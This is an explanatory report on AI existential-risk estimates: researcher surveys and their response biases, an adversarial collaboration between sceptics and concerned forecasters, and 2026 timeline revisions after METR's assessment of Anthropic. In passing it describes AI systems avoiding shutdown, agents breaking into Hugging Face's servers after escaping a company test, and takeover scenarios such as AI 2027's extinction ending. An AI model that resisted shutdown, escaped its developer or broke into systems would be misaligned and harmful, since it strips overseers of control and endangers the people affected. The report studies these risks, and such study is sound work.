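Saeri and colleagues also write that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. That was the median for the AI specialists alone. The study omits the median for the superforecasters, the largest group, which was 0.38 percent.

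In a survey about what should happen with AI, rather than what will, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the survey on 7 November 2026.

Only 34 percent of respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey preferred slower progress, and the incidents of 2026 may well have changed many minds since then. But AI Impacts asked about the speed of all AI projects, and a researcher might want the few companies with the most powerful models to slow down while everyone else carries on. The more recent result also depends on who was invited and how many replied. It is good evidence that support for restraint now extends beyond campaigners, but much weaker evidence of how far opinion has moved.

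### Who answers

About 15 percent of the people invited to take the 2023 survey responded, so the nonrespondents could in principle have changed the result. If they would all have answered zero, the true median would be zero. The response rate is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a rate of about 10 percent for an invitation list of over 20,000. The respondents could still be unrepresentative, so Grace looked for signs that people worried about AI were more likely to take part.

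She thinks they probably were. A few people in AI safety wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. Few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction, since 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the last page.

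Some of the bias went the other way. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited.

People who avoid the survey because they disapprove of it are harder to study. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected from such research, such as shifting attention from present risks to long-term ones. Twelve answers are too few to show how common that view is. Grace's checks make it very unlikely that enthusiasts produced the 5 percent median, but they can't rule out a moderate upward bias from missing sceptics.

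The best of those checks also weakens the survey. If people who have hardly thought about the question give the same median as those who have, expertise has little effect on the median. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant doubted that so broad a group could all be experts. Another replied that the survey was meant for experts in machine learning, who weren't assumed to know much about risk. That description is fair. The respondents know how AI systems work, but the answer also depends on how governments, companies and armies would behave.

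A high response rate doesn't make a survey representative if the researchers invite an unusual group. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012–13. People who had attended conferences on AGI had the highest response rate, 65 percent, and gave "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 24 percent. Among the hundred most cited AI authors, 29 percent responded and the average was 8 percent. In a Greek association of AI researchers, 10 percent responded and the average was 6 percent. The conference attendees had already shown an interest in the subject, and they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted or organised the conferences.

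*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University of people who had come to hear about existential risk. The survey adapted AI Impacts' general question, and before the event the average answer was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' average in 2023. Small changes to the question and two years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but most of it is probably due to who chose to attend.

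The same kind of selection applies to Bay Area safety researchers, who chose their careers partly because they thought the danger was serious. No survey has sampled them separately, but surveys of the wider safety community suggest that they aren't typical of AI researchers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, two and a half times the AI researchers' median from December 2024. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people working on long-term AI risk, also produced notably higher estimates than three previous anonymous surveys, according to one commenter.

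This doesn't show which group is right. Safety researchers have spent more time on the question, but also more time among people who agree with them. The general surveys also have a gap. AI Impacts draws its names from conferences where the leading AI companies now publish less, and Portfolio reports that the survey's authors expect researchers at those companies to be underrepresented. Many of these researchers work in the Bay Area and see the most capable systems first. They may have joined because they feared AI or because they didn't, and they have a financial interest in its success, so including too few of them could bias the results in either direction.

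Some researchers outside California also give very high estimates. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic were three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, who said 60 to 80 percent. Others called the evidence for such a catastrophe very weak. A third group, whose view would be missing from any median, wouldn't give a number because they thought nobody knew enough to estimate one.

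## Why does argument so rarely bring the two sides together?

One explanation for the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists is that they never properly heard each other out. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected this after the 2022 tournament, where participants had to discuss AI alongside a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested the idea in a follow-up in April and May 2023. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, describe each other's views fairly, and look for evidence that would change their minds.

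### Eight weeks of discussion

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited eleven sceptics who had given extinction from AI a probability below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to give a probability above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

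The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
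|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* defines existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Billions of people living under permanent AI control would not count. One commenter found the focus on extinction confusing because they had thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

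Argument seems to have caused little of the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously after GPT-4's release than they had expected. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, a fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

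Misunderstanding doesn't explain much either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both positions, and each group's account of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had written. The sceptics could explain why an AI system might seek power, and the concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be hard. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach. Three of the eleven concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, though most people on both sides were satisfied.

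The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so 22 randomly chosen researchers might be less stubborn. But small changes of mind are common in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

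### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's estimates for 2100. The participants made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried. Its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. On average, though, learning the answer would shrink the typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

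The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. People argue constantly about AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many kinds of task, but these would not do much to change either group's views.

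A consistent sceptic also can't think she is likely to move far. Her estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, she can't think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will ever reach 1 percent, because a tenth of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. So expecting to move little doesn't show that she is closed-minded, since she may be willing to move a long way if something happens that she considers very unlikely.

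The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the sort of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. But it doesn't settle the METR question, because agents that can break into a company's servers may not be able to keep themselves running once people try to shut them down.

Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. This could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as evidence that something surprising had happened.

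The groups came much closer when they looked further ahead. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

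The thousand-year question also covered disasters milder than extinction, but that can't fully explain why the two sides agreed on it. They still disagreed when the organisers asked about one such disaster, in which AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their median estimates were 32 percent and 1 percent.

### An evening at Harvard

A much shorter discussion changed more minds among people newer to the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a thirteen-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate among those 89 of the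 chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band.

Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven moved up. None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down, though these numbers are too small to show a trend.

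We would expect this pattern if people were responding to new information. Someone who already knows an argument has presumably allowed for it, so hearing it again shouldn't change her mind. That would also help explain why eight weeks of discussion had so little effect in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, since the participants had either taken part in the tournament or already worked on related questions.

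The survey doesn't show that the newcomers moved in the right direction. Soares was both the speaker and one of the survey's two authors, and some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A persuasive sceptic might have moved a similar audience the other way, but nobody has tested this.

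### What the disagreements are about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find where opposing arguments diverge without bringing the speakers together. They used Lex Fridman's podcast, on which guests had been discussing AI since 2018. They first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

Language models did nearly all of the analysis. They first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and GPT-4.1 combined their work. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.

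Next, the models compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, in 9,182 pairs. They classified 7,526 of the pairs as contradictory and looked for the premises responsible. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it didn't depend on any other disagreement in the same pair.

For example, the models found three root disagreements between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) figures are at opposite ends of the range. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people's long history of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

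The table gives the averages for pairs that disagreed about existential risk. Definitions account for most of the remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, well above their share of the premises. The contrast with facts is partly because speakers tend to pick facts that their listeners already accept. For example, Yampolskiy said that perpetual motion machines are impossible, which LeCun would be unlikely to dispute.

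The method's reliability is harder to judge. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from thirty summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries that language models had written, so they could have missed anything the summaries left out or distorted. They had also reviewed an earlier version's output for the same thirty summaries and reported problems with it, so their second review was less independent than a review of new summaries would have been.

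People checked only this extraction step, but the main finding depends on the later ones. For the later steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed, though two models can agree because they make the same mistake. The two worker models found the same conflict 74 percent of the time and traced it to exactly the same premises 60 percent of the time. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same label in about 85 percent of cases.

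Some of the labels are doubtful. The models classed Yampolskiy's claim that existential risks allow no second chance as a fact, although it depends on a prediction about how a failure would unfold. Such labels make the exact percentages unreliable, but they weaken the broad finding less, because relabelling that claim as a forecast would make forecasts even more prominent.

The method is most likely to miss differences in values, because people often don't state their values. But the models found more of these differences in the podcast's debate about AI companions, where value judgments caused about a third of the disagreements, so they can at least detect such disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants also had two months to discover a clash of values, but their main differences were about timing, AI systems' goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how society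 would respond.

### Successor or normal technology

Many of these forecasts and causal claims come from one of two pictures of what AI is. Doomers tend to see advanced AI as a successor to humanity, an agent that could quickly become impossible to control. The concerned participants in the 2023 project compared it to the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. On this view, the history of electricity or the internet is a poor guide to AI, because neither could make plans.

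The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the other view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and think it could eventually automate most cognitive work, but gradually. In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan divides a technology's progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the products early, and eventually everyone else changes how they live and work. Each stage takes time, and a model that does well in tests may still be far from a useful product.

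Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. They think a system could match the best humans only through long experience of the real world, which better software design can't replace, so even AI systems that did AI research would have to wait for it. They expect people to have time to notice problems and to keep the job of controlling AI systems. They accept that they might be wrong, and say this would be more likely if AI systems did start to improve themselves.

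Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answered with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control without alignment would be enough to keep people safe.

The two sides look for danger in different places. If AI does harm mainly through its use in hospitals, banks and armies, slow adoption gives everyone time to find the faults. But a system that escapes from its developer could do harm before it has any customers. The Hugging Face attack began in a company's own test, so slow adoption would not have prevented it. People did notice and contain it, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect with an ordinary technology. Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed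 to another, and to find a middle ground between theirs and that of *AI 2027*.

### What both camps have agreed in writing

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless wrote a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. They wrote it after a workshop that July, where several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

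Both camps expect AI to be a normal technology until someone builds what they call "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if someone built and deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. They disagree about how likely that is.

Both camps also thought it possible that AI systems would outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. So we can't tell which camp is right from a record test score or an embarrassing failure.

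They agreed on several practical points too:

- Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors, and the law should protect whistleblowers better.
- Governments need the expertise to follow what the companies are doing.
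- An intelligence explosion in secret, or anything close to one, would be dangerous.

These commitments are specific enough that a company automating its own research in secret would be going against the advice of both camps, even though only one of them expects superintelligence to result. Their main remaining disagreement on safety is about how much to rely on methods of control other than alignment. Kokotajlo's side thinks these methods will fail as AI systems become more superhuman, so that solving alignment is essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor give them a larger role.

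Some of the questions that divide the two sides may still be answered early. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That commits him to a test, but "fairly general-purpose" is vague enough that people could easily disagree about whether it has been met.

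### How two reasonable people can stay apart

People come to AI with very different priors, which are the probabilities they give before considering the evidence in question. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors can't have different estimates if those estimates are common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is a problem.

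Two people can agree on what the evidence means, reason correctly and still end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999, and a doomer puts it at 25 percent, or 1 to 3. They then see an incident that both consider ten times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. By Bayes' theorem, each should multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic moves to 10 to 999, or about 1 percent, and the doomer to 10 to 3, or about 77 percent. The gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

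More evidence would eventually bring them together. After four independent incidents of that strength, the sceptic would be at about 91 percent and the doomer above 99.9 percent. They would also converge if the evidence kept pointing to safety. But evidence this strong is rare, and doomers fear that the most convincing kind will arrive too late to act on.

In practice people don't even agree on how strong the evidence is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of the question of whether an AI system will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine a system that defies a government, while a sceptic will imagine a trivial case that only technically counts, so both could forecast yes and mean different events.

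The two groups in the 2023 project gave arguments different weight as evidence. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theory. A sceptic might put the chance of doom at 0.1 percent, and think she would meet a persuasive argument for it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. Meeting one should then raise her estimate only to about 0.11 percent, however well she understands the argument. The concerned participants thought they could learn something about unprecedented events from such theorising, so the same argument moved them further.

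The sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. On Fridman's podcast, the investor Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that warnings of extinction contain no testable hypothesis. Doomers reply that building something smarter than humanity is the extraordinary step, so its builders should have to show that it is safe. Each side can therefore count a lack of decisive evidence in its own favour.

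The question of who bears the burden of proof is partly about what to do, and a low estimate of the risk doesn't settle it. Several sceptics in the project gave low figures but still wanted people to take the danger seriously. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity than to a 25 percent chance. Another wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the sceptics had broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1 to 1 percent was "frighteningly high".

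## How soon do forecasters expect the danger, and why did their dates move in 2026?

The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed mostly about speed. In 2026, many of the worried people decided that AI was moving faster than even they had expected. That November, the group behind *AI 2027* forecast that AI systems able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed the work. Around the same time, several well-known safety researchers warned about the coming year.

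### Why an early date raises the risk

A person's p(doom) can rise when her timelines shorten, even if she learns nothing new about how hard alignment is. If her p(doom) is the probability of catastrophe by 2050, then an earlier arrival of superintelligence leaves more years before 2050 in which something could go wrong. Many people also think superintelligence would be more dangerous if it came soon.

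Suppose a researcher is sure that someone will eventually build superintelligence. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if it arrives within three years and 15 percent if it arrives later. If she thinks an early arrival is 20 percent likely, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 15, or 20 percent. After reading news about AI progress, she raises the likelihood of an early arrival to 60 percent. Her overall estimate rises to 30 percent, even though her estimate of the danger in each case hasn't changed.

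In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano explained why he thinks haste is dangerous. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that the AI companies have weak security. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, he said, there is a good chance that the system or the method for building it would be leaked or stolen. He also doubted that the companies' risk assessment was mature enough to notice problems in time. According to the summary in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he fears that China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and that the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going badly wrong.

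Alignment research needs time as well. Christiano thinks no current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, which would leave people very little time to check it.

An early arrival might help humanity, because there will presumably be fewer drones and robots in 2027 than in 2040. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano lists both among the advantages AI systems would have in a conflict with humanity, but he also lists hacking, persuasion and new weapons, which don't depend on a large stock of robots.

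### AI 2027 and the model behind its dates

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027, overtake the best AI researchers a few months later, and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company races on and the AI exterminates humanity, and another in which the company slows down in time and people keep control.

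AI 2027 gave 2027 as the single most likely year for these events, but its authors' median dates were later. The median can fall after the most likely year because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of later dates. An invention that someone expects in three years could easily take fifteen, but it can't arrive more than three years early.

To estimate dates, the group starts with METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. As a simplified example, suppose AI could do all of a company's programming once it could complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at about four hours on METR's chart in early 2026, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Getting from four hours to 2,000 takes about nine doublings, so AI would reach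 the threshold in early 2029 if each doubling took four months, or in the middle of 2031 if each took seven.

The group's model also allows for AI speeding up its own development. AI systems that write code well help researchers build the next system sooner, which shortens the later doublings. This effect is limited because experiments use scarce computing power and someone has to judge which ones are worth running, a skill the forecasters call "research taste". In their model, AI can take over research completely only when both its programming and its research taste are good enough. They have also looked at AI companies' revenue as a rough check, since software that could do most office work should bring in a large share of what office workers earn.

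Small changes in these assumptions can move the date by years, and the group has changed them several times. In December 2025 it published a new version of the model with later dates, mainly because it expected less help from AI before programming was fully automated. In April 2026 it moved the dates earlier because it estimated that task lengths were doubling about every four months, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again.

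By then the forecasters were focusing on the arrival of what they call a "superhuman AI researcher". An AI company reaches this point, roughly, when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group, and in August he gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen before 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

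### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the evidence that did most to change their minds. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, not all of them full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined the company's data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

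METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers progress on "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a clear right answer. The researchers were less sure about messier work.

This conclusion rested mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the company's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

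The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's look worse than they are.

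METR guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not responsible for the acceleration. Employees told the researchers that AI mostly helped people do their work and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

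In informal polls and interviews, the same employees said that with Anthropic's best internal model they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, users of the company's Mythos 5 model had reported about half that. Yet the company was progressing only twice as fast. Some employees probably overestimated their gains, and some of the time they saved may have gone into less important work. Research also has to wait for experiments to finish, however quickly people write the code.

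METR saw no sign that Anthropic would run short of data, computing power or new ideas in the next twelve months. But the researchers weren't confident in that assessment, and they had changed their minds about such bottlenecks several times as they learned more. Team members also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would risk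 giving other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but depends on it for access.

Despite the redactions, METR was able to publish its estimate of how fast the scores were rising, so other people can at least dispute the method. They have much less evidence for judging whether AI caused the rise or whether it will continue, and the forecasts for 2027 depend on both.

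### How forecasters got from 2 to 1.7

Five days later Kokotajlo's group published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate.

A short calculation gives about the same answer. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI adds 0.72, bringing the rate to 1.72 times the old one. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8, or 1.74 (2 to the power of 0.8) if the causes are assumed to multiply one another rather than add.

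The table repeats the first calculation for other overall rates, and for the case where AI causes only half of the extra progress.

| Overall rate, compared with the past | Rate due to AI, if it causes 80% of the extra | Rate due to AI, if it causes 50% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

So METR's report is compatible with anything from a mild speed-up to one much larger than 1.7 times. The forecasters knew the inputs were uncertain, but even their central figure shocked them. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The central figure also put Anthropic five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

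Lifland and colleagues think a speed-up of 1.7 in the company's overall progress is much more significant than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Much of that progress comes from using more computing power, and helping programmers work faster doesn't make chips arrive any sooner.

### The forecast of 10 November

The forecasters now all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than the top human experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. They tried several methods of estimating when the AI researcher would arrive.

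| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
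| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the six methods point to 2027, but they aren't all independent. Several use figures from Anthropic or METR, so if Anthropic's recent gains turn out to be temporary, several of these dates will be wrong together. The third method also extrapolates very far beyond its data. Anthropic introduced its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and by the company's own count, Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. But the series covers only a few months, and the hardest research may be the last that AI takes over.

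The February 2027 estimate is the least convincing. The group took a model in which such a speed-up had less than a 4 percent chance, discarded every run that didn't produce one, and read the date from the rest. That is a legitimate way to learn from evidence if the model is basically sound, but when something so improbable under the model happens, the model itself may be wrong, and then the few remaining runs aren't a good guide to what comes next. The group considered several explanations for the model's failure without reaching a firm conclusion. When it also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

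Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned readers that their modelling might contain errors. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Their forecast assumed that nobody would slow down, so it would not have been wrong if governments or companies took that advice and 2027 passed without incident.

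### What the warnings said

Christiano was worried before METR reported. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought full automation could easily take from several months to several years.

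He went further in November, when he gave three public lectures named after Geoffrey Hinton and the interview with Patel, speaking for himself in both. People quote three different figures from that month:

- He saw a 1 in 3 chance that, within a year and without any slowing down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.
- He considered an AI takeover roughly a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This figure had no deadline.
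- He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

The 1 in 3 is the chance that such a system will exist. His figure for takeover is lower, which makes sense because an AI able to overthrow a government might not try or might not succeed. The 10 percent could be consistent with the other two figures even though multiplying the 1 in 3 by the coin flip gives about 17 percent, because the coin flip has no deadline and applies only if people build AI as fast as they can.

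In April 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with no deadline. He now put the chance of a takeover in a single year at nearly half that. But he also said in 2023 that the risk would be far higher if people made no effort to prevent it, so the coin-flip estimate may not be much of a change in how dangerous he thinks a careless race would be. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given ten years earlier, apart from the timing. Christiano wants the companies to stop work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their systems and research secrets from theft.

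Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, meaning that this would happen if current trends simply continued. If AI research goes through the feedback loop, she expects the resulting systems to be able to overpower human civilisation very easily. She gave no probability in the remarks that Mother Jones quotes. She also agreed that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

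Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR itself considered it only plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of those models causing a catastrophe was low.

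Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, responded to the new forecast by giving a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally in the coming year, according to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026). The cause could be death, enslavement, or collateral damage such as a major war or the release of biological weapons. Because this figure includes outcomes other than extinction, he could think extinction within the year much less likely.

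Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon found such wording confusing, because some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence.

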